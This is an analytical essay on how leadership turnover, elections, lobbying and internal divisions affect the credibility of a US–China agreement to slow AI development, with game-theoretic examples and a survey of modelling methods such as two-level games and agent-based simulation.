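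The extra incentive exists only if citizens can remove the leaders of both countries fairly easily. Otherwise, the minimum δ is the same as for two unitary states. The incentive also weakens when a leader is about to leave office anyway. Citizens cannot easily remove Xi, and the US Constitution bars Trump from winning another term, so fear of losing office is unlikely to hold either man to an AI agreement.

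McGillivray and Smith assume that everyone in a country wants the same thing from foreign policy, so a new leader is willing to resume cooperation. The calculation with q assumes instead that the new leader wants to race. Which assumption is more realistic depends on who put the new leader in power and why.

Even a successor with the same goals may cause trouble at first. *The Turnover Trap* (2007), by the political scientist Scott Wolford, models leaders whose opponents do not know how resolved they are. A new leader does not inherit her predecessor's reputation, so she has a reason to be tough early on. The model fits bargaining over the terms of an AI agreement well, because the side that seems more willing to walk away may get a better deal. It fits the example race less well when both leaders have an L of 60, because a leader who appears determined to race gives her rival a reason to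 race too.

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested whether bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 were more likely to end early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Such changes made non-democracies more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date but had no effect in democracies.

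This distinction makes the test more informative than a count of new leaders. The same party stayed in power when Reagan's vice-president succeeded him in 1989, but power passed to a different coalition when Trump succeeded Biden. Leeds and Mattes, in *Change in Source of Leader Support*, have extended the data to every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies' policies on alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions were more stable than those of nondemocracies. But on trade, a new leader whose supporters differed from the predecessor's made policy change more likely in both.

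Trade may be a better guide to AI than alliances are. Like tariffs, chip controls and safety rules create clear winners and losers at home, and the losers can ask a new government for relief. An alliance is also easy to keep in most years, whereas each side would be tempted in every round to break an agreement to be Careful.

Other researchers doubt that democracies are especially reliable even as allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that shifting majorities make it hard for a democracy to stick to one policy. By contrast, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007) found that democracy made leaders less likely to break the terms of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, as did linking the alliance to other issues.

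Changes in the groups behind a leader can also end hostility, and *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* argues that they are a fundamental reason why rivalries end. *A certain gamble* (2023), by contrast, argues that a new leader may be more conciliatory, but that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end the rivalry. On that view, a friendlier president or party secretary would not by itself end the competition over AI.

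### What survived the change from Biden to Trump

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered officials to review what their agencies had done under Biden's order.

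An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, so companies and foreign governments had six months' warning that it might not last. Biden's vice-president, Kamala Harris, had helped promote his AI policy and would probably have kept the order if she had won, so turnover is a good explanation for its revocation.

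Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that emphasised competitiveness and national security. It kept working with companies on voluntary tests, including tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, so a foreign observer who judged only by the name would have overestimated the change.

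The American position at international summits shifted more clearly. In 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. In Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a joint statement on AI that China supported, and Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The new president's hostility to safety rules may have led to the refusal, but there were other possible reasons. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused, saying that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security.

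Other policies lasted. Biden and Trump both kept Nvidia's most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, though Trump's administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion rule. Federal agencies also kept their chief AI officers and extra checks on high-risk uses of AI.

Some of the largest changes since then have happened under one president. Trump's administration began by attacking Biden's safety rules, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend two models over a security flaw, and that September it agreed to discuss AI risks with China. Dangerous new capabilities and that summer's security incidents are more likely reasons for this shift than who was in office.

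### What Xi's long tenure makes credible

Xi has led China since 2012, and in 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms. An American president can therefore expect to deal with the same person for several years, which lowers q on the Chinese side in the near term. Xi also has a reason to protect his reputation, because he may still be in power when the next agreement comes up.

Xi's tenure does not solve the problem of time inconsistency. In 2015, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. If they were right, China broke it under the same leader who had made it. Xi's tenure also does not guarantee that ministries, cities and companies will obey him.

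Xi was born in 1953 and has no designated successor, and the longer he stays in power, the more depends on what happens after he leaves. Leeds and colleagues found that commitments by nondemocracies are at risk when a leader with different supporters takes over, so China may be a reliable partner for years and then become much less predictable. A ten-year agreement with China might be less risky than one with the United States for the first two years but riskier for the last five.

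### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

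American and Chinese officials had met earlier, under Biden, for a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round before he left office. Turnover cannot explain that delay, because Biden and Xi were both in power throughout. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new dialogue moved slowly in its first two months. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that when the presidents met on 19 November, it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover and how it would work.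 It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for that month.

After the talks, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described this as a ban on letting AI take major military actions by itself. The agreement goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A future president could deny that the agreement covered a particular weapon, and there would be no published text to disprove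 the claim.

According to The Straits Times, Trump assured Xi that there would be no trouble between them "as long as you and I are in charge", which tied good relations to the two men staying in power. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions, so that presidents no longer have to settle every dispute.

So far, American domestic politics has not disrupted the talks. Republicans suffered losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University argued in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that this had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had a reason to present relations as stable. A midterm election is also a weak test of whether a commitment can outlast a leader,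 because the president stays in office.

The incident channel may survive a new president more easily than an agreement to slow down would. Each side benefits from warnings about escaped AI agents even if both are racing, so a successor with a low L could still want to keep the channel. Neglect is a greater danger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need permanent technical staff.

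Revoking Biden's order removed one federal reporting requirement that could have supported a national reporting channel. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a national channel would work better with a national rule.

### Making a commitment harder to undo

A leader can make a commitment harder for her successors to break, but doing so also makes a bad commitment harder to correct.

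| Remedy | How a successor can escape | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or fail to enforce it | Officials may have to wait for Congress when the technology changes |
| Treaty | Give notice and withdraw | Both countries must agree to any new terms |
| Independent agency | Appoint new heads or cut its budget | Elected leaders cannot easily correct its mistakes |
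| Verification | Expel the inspectors, which warns the rival | Companies and armed forces find it harder to keep secrets |
| Sunk costs | Pay to rebuild what the country gave up | The country responds more slowly if its rival cheats |

If Congress had put the reporting rules in Biden's order into a statute, a later president could not have revoked them alone, but might still not have enforced them. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it in 2025. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. Trump did this in 2019 when he withdrew from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

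Rigidity is a serious drawback in an AI commitment because the technology changes quickly. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A treaty that fixed this threshold might soon cover many harmless models and miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power. An agency could update the threshold, but a new president might then choose the people who set it.

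Verification helps by reducing what a cheater can gain before the other side responds. Suppose inspectors discover a breach early enough to cut the payoff from cheating in the example race from 68 to 64. Cheating then yields 16 points more than mutual racing, down from 20. With a δ of 0.6, the agreement can survive a q of up to about 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without inspectors.

Sunk costs can change what a successor wants to do. Suppose an agreement leads both countries to dismantle some of their largest computing clusters, and rebuilding enough to go Fast would lower a new leader's payoff by 10 points. If her L is 20, going Fast against a Careful rival now gives her 58, while staying Careful gives her 60, so she stays Careful. If the rival goes Fast, she still does better by rebuilding and going Fast too, which gives her 38 instead of 32.8. She therefore matches her rival,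 as a leader with an L of 60 would have done without having to rebuild.

If rebuilding lowers her payoff by less than 8 points, she goes Fast whatever her rival does. If it lowers her payoff by more than 15.2 points, she stays Careful even when her rival goes Fast, and a rival who knows this can exploit her.

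## Do leaders race to stay in power?

A leader who wants to keep her job may race harder or more cautiously than is best for her country, depending on what would get her dismissed. Suppose a country has a loss value (L) of 60 in the example race, so it does best by matching its rival. If voters would dismiss its leader for letting the rival win, and office is worth 20 points to her, her own L is 40 and she always goes Fast. If she cares only about staying in office and can do so only by winning, her L is 0.

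Fear of blame for a disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose a leader has an L of 20, but she values a disaster at −100 instead of 0 because it would also end her career in disgrace.

| The leader's expected payoff | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| She is Careful | 60 | 16.8 |
| She is Fast | 52 | 28 |

On the usual scale, her L has risen from 20 to 60. If the rival's leader is in the same position, both sides choosing Careful is now an equilibrium, although both choosing Fast is still one too.

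Punishing a leader equally for defeat and disaster still favours speed. If the leader of the country with an L of 60 would lose an office worth 30 points after either one, winning is the only outcome that keeps her in office. Her own L is therefore about 46, which is just low enough for her always to go Fast.

### What research on war suggests

Political scientists have studied these incentives mainly in war. In work published in 1999 and 2003, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues argued that a leader survives by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support she needs to stay in office. She can offer them private rewards, such as money and jobs, or successes that benefit everyone, such as victory. A ruler with $10 million to give away can pay $100,000 each to a coalition of 100 people, but only $1 each to a coalition of 10 million. Members of the small coalition may stay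 loyal after a defeat as long as the ruler keeps paying them. A leader who answers to millions has to succeed, so she avoids wars she expects to lose and tries hard to win those she enters.

Democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies, but this record does not by itself show whether they put in more effort or choose their wars better. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, argue that leaders with more to gain personally accept worse odds, so autocracies may lose more often because they start less promising wars.

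Jackson and Morelli define political bias as a leader's share of the gains from a war divided by her share of the costs. Suppose two equally rich countries each have an even chance of winning. War destroys 10 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes another 20 per cent of the loser's. The expected spoils are 10 per cent of a country's wealth and the expected losses are 20 per cent, so a leader wants war only if her bias is above 2. If neither leader is biased and the countries can sign an enforceable treaty, a payment can always prevent war. If both leaders are biased enough, both want war and no payment can prevent it. Without enforcement, even two unbiased countries may go to war. This is discouraging for AI, because no outside authority could enforce a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

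In the example race, a country with an L of 60 gains 40 points by winning instead of losing safely. If its leader gives that gain a weight above about 1.7, because she would control the winning system or get the credit for it, she always goes Fast. If she gives it a weight below 0.3, she is always Careful. Jackson and Morelli note that a leader's bias can fall below 1 when she fears losing office after a lost war.

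Leaders who are losing have a further reason to take risks. George Downs and David Rocke pointed out in 1994 that voters often cannot judge whether a war is worth fighting, so they punish leaders for bad results. This deters leaders from starting doubtful wars, but it encourages a leader who is losing one to fight on. She expects to lose office if she settles, but if she fights on she might still win, and further losses would hardly worsen her own position. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Hein Goemans later argued that Germany's leaders raised their aims in the First World War as their prospects worsened, because they expected a moderate defeat to ruin them as surely as a total one.

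A leader with an L of 0 would gamble in the same way over AI. She would prefer a 6 per cent chance of winning safely and a 90 per cent chance of disaster to a 5 per cent chance of winning and no risk of disaster. The danger is greatest when a leader is behind and expects voters or colleagues to remove her for it.

Public statements can also change what a leader does. James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a threat and backs down suffers politically at home, which he called an audience cost, and that this risk makes her threats more believable abroad. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found that leaders usually avoided threats clear enough to commit them to act.

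A promise to be Careful could bind a leader in the same way. When her L is 20 and her rival is Careful, she keeps the promise if the penalty for breaking it is more than 8 points. A vow never to slow down can also bind her. When her L is 60 and her rival is Careful, she gets 80 points by being Careful and 76 by going Fast, so a penalty of just over 4 points for slowing down is enough to make her race.

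Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that some autocrats also face audience costs. When other elites can remove an autocrat, his threats seem about as credible as a democratic leader's. Dictators who personally control the army and security services face much lower audience costs. She later found that military juntas and dictators of this kind start more disputes than civilian party regimes. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether senior Chinese officials could still remove Xi Jinping, so it is hard to say which group China now resembles.

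These findings about war may not carry over to technology. A war has a visible beginning and usually a recognisable loser, whereas voters may not know which country is ahead in AI, or whether being second has harmed them. The harm may also come after the leader responsible has left office, and the worst disasters would leave few voters alive to punish anyone. In the example with the table, the leader chooses Careful against a Careful rival only if she thinks she is more than 50 per cent likely to be blamed if a disaster happens.

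### What voters want and what Trump promised

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. In a Pew survey released in November 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But the Gallup wording that Gold quotes doesn't mention a Chinese victory, so the answers are weak evidence of the average voter's L.

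President Trump took a different position from most of these voters. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech* reports that he described a race with China with no "second place". He also said he had been reluctant to cooperate with China because the United States was leading.

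Trump's statement that the race has no second place, taken literally, implies that his L is close to 0. Fear of losing office cannot easily explain this position, since the Constitution bars him from another term and polls suggest that restraint would be popular. He isn't gambling for resurrection either, because he believes his side is ahead. He may want to protect his party's donors or the economy, or he may believe what he said.

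His vow is also a weak commitment. Most voters would probably not punish him for breaking it, so any audience cost would have to come from investors, donors and executives, and even they disagree. Those at lunch with Trump that day included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had played down the danger.

### Talk of China as an argument at home

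American companies have used the race with China to ask for different things. In 2025, the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. According to International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*, OpenAI, which the *New York Times* was suing over its use of copyrighted material, argued that America would lose if it could not train models on such material. Meta argued that open-source models, which it was then releasing, were essential to beating China. Both companies may have believed their arguments, but each argued for what its own business needed.

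Politicians have used the race in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice-President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Abiri objects that leads in AI don't last, and reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such a brief lead may add little to national security, but it could still help a politician win an election or a company raise money.

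Campaign groups funded partly by the AI industry took both sides of the argument to voters. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections), wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $125 million. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

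Leading the Future (2025) described its purpose as ensuring that the United States leads the world in AI, but its first two advertisements, described in Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, made different arguments. One supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, and praised investment in American technology "so we can defeat China", without mentioning AI. The other attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, for threatening innovation and local jobs. The first advertisement was part of a Republican primary campaign, so it would give a foreign government little evidence of American strategy.

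### The November 2026 elections

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave politicians reason to think that supporting the AI industry could lose them votes. Democrats won control of Congress, and voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that more than half of voters saw them as a major factor.

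It is harder to show that AI decided the result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. The article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo offers some evidence of a separate effect. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 per cent to 25. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic could instead have adopted the party's position on data centres.

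Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting slower AI progress. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 13 per cent distrust of AI or the industry. A voter worried about her water supply might accept a company training the same model in another state. But if enough places refuse, the opposition could slow AI development anyway. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium.

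Some politicians facing voters changed course before the election. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", then announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. Trump, who was not on the ballot, kept supporting data centres, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that built them abroad. We would expect this contrast if accountability matters, but two politicians are too few to establish that it does.

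Campaign money had mixed results. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. In New York, Bores lost his primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that a group linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Senator Darline Graham's campaign in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

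Backing a winning candidate also does not guarantee his loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. But in Congress, the group's allies only have to block laws. NDTV Profit quotes the group's spokesman pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it.

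### AI that keeps a regime in power

An autocrat who does not fear elections may still want AI to prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this in China. It combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and the software registrations of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI.

When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police and other security agencies there bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Some other local change, such as economic growth, might have affected both unrest and purchases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using only the unrest predicted by local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to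 0.38 standard deviations.

They then examined whether the technology reduced protests. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in places whose security agencies had one standard deviation more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This supports the claim that police AI suppresses unrest, although the places that bought more of it may have differed in ways the study did not measure.

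The purchases also helped the industry. A company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture where recent unrest had been above the median. Some were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI. Their data cover facial recognition, not the large models at the centre of the current race.

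The results still suggest that staying in power is a motive for developing AI, separate from beating another country. In the example race, the effect of this motive depends on whether a regime must go Fast to get AI that keeps it in power. Suppose a regime has an L of 20, and such AI is worth another 60 points to it whoever wins, as long as there is no disaster. Winning is then worth 160 and losing safely 80, so its L rises to 50 and it matches its rival, because it now has more to lose from a disaster. But if a regime with an L of 60 must go Fast to get the AI, a benefit of 5 points is enough to make it go Fast against a Careful rival, and an American promise to slow down would not remove that benefit.

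## How can a race between divided players be modelled?

Economists and political scientists have several ways to model a player whose members disagree, but few AI race models published since 2025 use them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models each government as a single player that chooses at a public review date whether to pause or advance its programme. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also models each state as a single player. One state tries to convince the other that it would not abuse a decisive lead, so that the other has no reason to attack first.

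*AI Sovereignty* (2026) partly models the inside of the state, tracing how conditions at several levels, such as the workforce and electricity supply, affect national power. The model is qualitative and gives no numerical predictions. Roussel and colleagues leave the "nested games" among people inside each nation to future work. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticises existing models more generally for neglecting the social context of AI development.

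| Method | What it adds | What it needs | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level game | People at home who must accept an agreement | The terms each would accept | Whether a deal is possible and whom it favours |
| Veto player analysis | Everyone who can block a change | Their preferences and the current policy | Which policies will last |
| Common agency | Several principals who reward one agent | What each would give to get its way | What the agent will do |
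| Group bargaining forecast | Everyone with influence over a decision | Their positions, influence and interest | A specific outcome |
| Agent-based simulation | Many actors who adapt over time | Rules for how each behaves | How a pattern could develop |
| Role-play | Moves that the modeller did not foresee | Players who understand their roles | What could happen, but not how often |

### Two-level games

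In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home whose support she needs. Her win-set is the set of agreements that would win ratification at home. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating limits on AI, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). The US Senate would ratify anything from 4 to 8. It thinks China could easily cheat on a weaker agreement and that a stricter one would cost too much. China's leaders would accept anything from 2 to 6. These ranges, called win-sets, overlap between 4 and 6. If the American negotiator wants strict terms, the Chinese negotiator wants lenient ones, and they meet in the middle of the overlap, they settle on 5.

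Now suppose China's military can veto the agreement and objects to inspections of its data centres.

| Strictest terms the military accepts | China's win-set | Overlap with the Senate's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no veto | 2 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 2 to 4.5 | 4 to 4.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | None | None |

A military limit of 4.5 helps the Chinese negotiator because he can truthfully say that he could not get 5 accepted at home. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that such constraints can strengthen a negotiator's position. But a limit of 3 prevents a deal, even though the Senate and China's leaders would both prefer 5 to no agreement.

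Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find the same limit to Schelling's idea in a model of trade talks. An executive can win concessions by pointing to a hawkish legislature only if the legislature is not too hawkish. When an election leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will accept, deeper divisions make ratification more likely to fail and weaken the executive's influence over the foreign country.

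Negotiators who knew everyone's limits would never sign an agreement that was bound to fail at home. Iida (*Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, 1996) therefore traces failed ratifications to uncertainty about what domestic actors want. Suppose the American negotiator can make one final offer, and the Chinese military's limit is either 6 or 4.5. She counts each point of strictness above 4 as a gain of 1, and no agreement as 0. The military would accept an offer of 4.5 in either case, which gains her 0.5. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the limit is 6, an offer of 6 gains her 1.2 on average, so she makes it and accepts a 40 per cent chance of failure.

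If she thinks that chance is only 20 per cent, an offer of 6 is worth 0.4, so she offers 4.5. The Chinese negotiator then benefits from her doubts even if his military would have accepted 6. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) similarly concludes that uncertainty about domestic politics can put ratification at risk and still leave the constrained negotiator better off on average.

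Division within a country can also make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose a legislature decides by simple majority, and 40 per cent of its members would accept only a cap on computing power, 40 per cent only inspections of labs, and 20 per cent either. Either agreement could pass with 60 per cent of the vote. If the first group had 80 per cent of the members instead, inspections would fail. A foreign government that would agree only to inspections could make a deal with the divided legislature but not the more united one.

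Ratifiers may also refuse an acceptable deal because they expect a better one. Humphreys allows for this in *Strategic Ratification* and finds that needing ratification usually helps negotiators, even when the ratifier would prefer any agreement to none. The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) points out that formal votes on international agreements are rare. Leaders who want to stay in office must still consider what voters will tolerate. Even if the Senate has no part in an informal understanding on AI, a model of that understanding may therefore need to include voters.

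### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of how veto players, the people or bodies whose consent is needed to change policy, make policy stable. Suppose two veto players set a country's AI rules on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. One wants 2 and the other wants 8. If the current policy is 7, close to a pause, the first would block any tightening and the second any loosening. A policy of 3, close to a sprint, would be equally stable. A single leader who wanted 2 could move the policy from 7 to 2 immediately.

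A third veto player who wanted 9.5 would widen the range of stable policies from 2–8 to 2–9.5. One who wanted 5 would leave that range as it is, because the other two already block every change that she would block. An analyst therefore needs to know how far apart the veto players are, as well as how many there are.

Whether vetoes favour caution depends on what happens if nobody agrees. The United States has no federal limit on the pace of AI development, so each institution that can block a law makes a sprint harder to stop. If Congress passed a permanent pause, the same institutions would make it harder to repeal. But if the pause expired each year unless they all renewed it, any one of them could end it.

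The theory is better at predicting which policies will last than what will replace them. It also depends on identifying the real veto players, who may have no legal veto. Commerce Department officials, for example, reportedly held up tighter chip controls without having one.

### Several principals and one lab

In 1986, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled common agency, in which several principals try to influence one agent. Each offers the agent a reward that depends on what she does. An AI lab's chief executive is in this position if investors can offer her capital, a government customer can offer contracts, and a mission board can let her keep her job.

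Suppose the chief executive must decide whether to release an AI model now or spend six months improving its safety. An immediate release is worth 20 to the investors. A delay is worth 15 to the board and 12 to the government customer, which wants a more reliable system. If she has no preference of her own, the board and the customer can together outbid the investors, by 27 to 20, although neither could do so alone. They must offer her about 20 between them, but the formal model does not determine how they split this amount.

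If the government cancels its contract and drops out, the investors win by 20 to 15. If it stays but wants speed because it fears a foreign rival, they win by 32 to 15. In either case the lab releases the model at once, although its investors, board and chief executive have not changed their preferences.

When each principal's offers fully reflect how much it values each outcome, the agent chooses the option with the highest total value to the principals and herself. The lab then acts like one player with a single set of payoffs. A modeller learns something new by splitting the lab into several principals only if one of them might leave, join or change its mind.

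*Trade Wars* models an international contest between governments that do not simply maximise their citizens' welfare. It examines two countries' trade policies, first when their governments act separately and then when they negotiate. A model of an AI race could follow the same two steps, but its author would have to estimate what each group within a player would give up for speed or safety, and the groups have reasons to exaggerate.

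### Forecasts of group bargaining

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, the author of *The War Trap*, later developed computer models that forecast particular political decisions. Experts on the issue list everyone who might influence the outcome and estimate what each wants, how much influence each has, and how much each cares. In a simple version, each participant's weight is their influence multiplied by how much they care.

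For example, suppose a lab is deciding how long to delay a release.

| Participant | Delay wanted, in months | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Chief executive | 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Government customer | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Safety team | 12 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |

A first forecast is the weighted median, the delay at which the running total of the weights, starting from the shortest delay, passes half of 164. Here it is the chief executive's two months. Bueno de Mesquita's models then simulate how participants might pressure each other into changing position. The forecast's accuracy depends on the estimates. If the safety team's influence were 100 instead of 30, the weighted median would be four months.

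Bueno de Mesquita has claimed that his forecasts are right about 90 per cent of the time, and cites an assessment by the CIA, which used his method. Critics reply that outsiders cannot check this figure properly, because many of the forecasts were confidential and he did not publish the full details of his software. Even a high success rate would not show that the bargaining model made the forecasts accurate, since the experts who supplied the estimates might have guessed the outcome without it. A better test would publish the estimates and the forecast before the decision, then compare the forecast with the experts' own predictions and with a simple weighted average, which here is 3.4 months.

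### Agent-based simulation

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of many actors who follow set rules and respond to each other. Researchers can use it to study changes that build up over time.

Suppose the five researchers in the earlier example, with loss values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90, now vote on their lab's speed every year. Whenever the lab goes Fast, the most cautious researcher resigns and the lab replaces her with someone whose loss value is 40. In the first year, both the rival and the lab go Fast. The researcher with a loss value of 90 leaves, and the median falls from 60 to 40. In the second year, the rival returns to Careful but the lab stays Fast, whereas a single player with a loss value of 60 would have returned to Careful too.

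Published simulations have mostly left out such internal changes. The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lets each AI company divide its effort between research, safety and products. It omits companies' private tests of whether a model is ready for release, and internal safety findings that never lead to a visible incident. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models to play users, developers and regulators. It represents each group by its average behaviour and leaves competition between regulatory agencies to future research.

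Using language models as the players adds another difficulty. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models followed extreme policies in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, while the people who had played it made more varied choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which language models play governments in a dispute over Greenland, warns that its results describe how a model responds to a prompt about a country, not the country itself.

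### Role-play

People can play the actors instead. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game they had tested at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. In the early versions, players chose their own roles and could try almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator.

A later version had eight roles and divided each organisation between two of them. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. On each turn, the players negotiated and then chose public and private actions. Each organisation had a limited supply of AI "talent" to use on research or products, and players rolled one die for each unit of talent to see whether a project succeeded. A separate "world chaos"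 score recorded global instability.

This design lets a chief executive and her head of research disagree about how to use the same staff. But the early results also showed a weakness, because many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do but knew much less about the people who run technology companies and AI labs.

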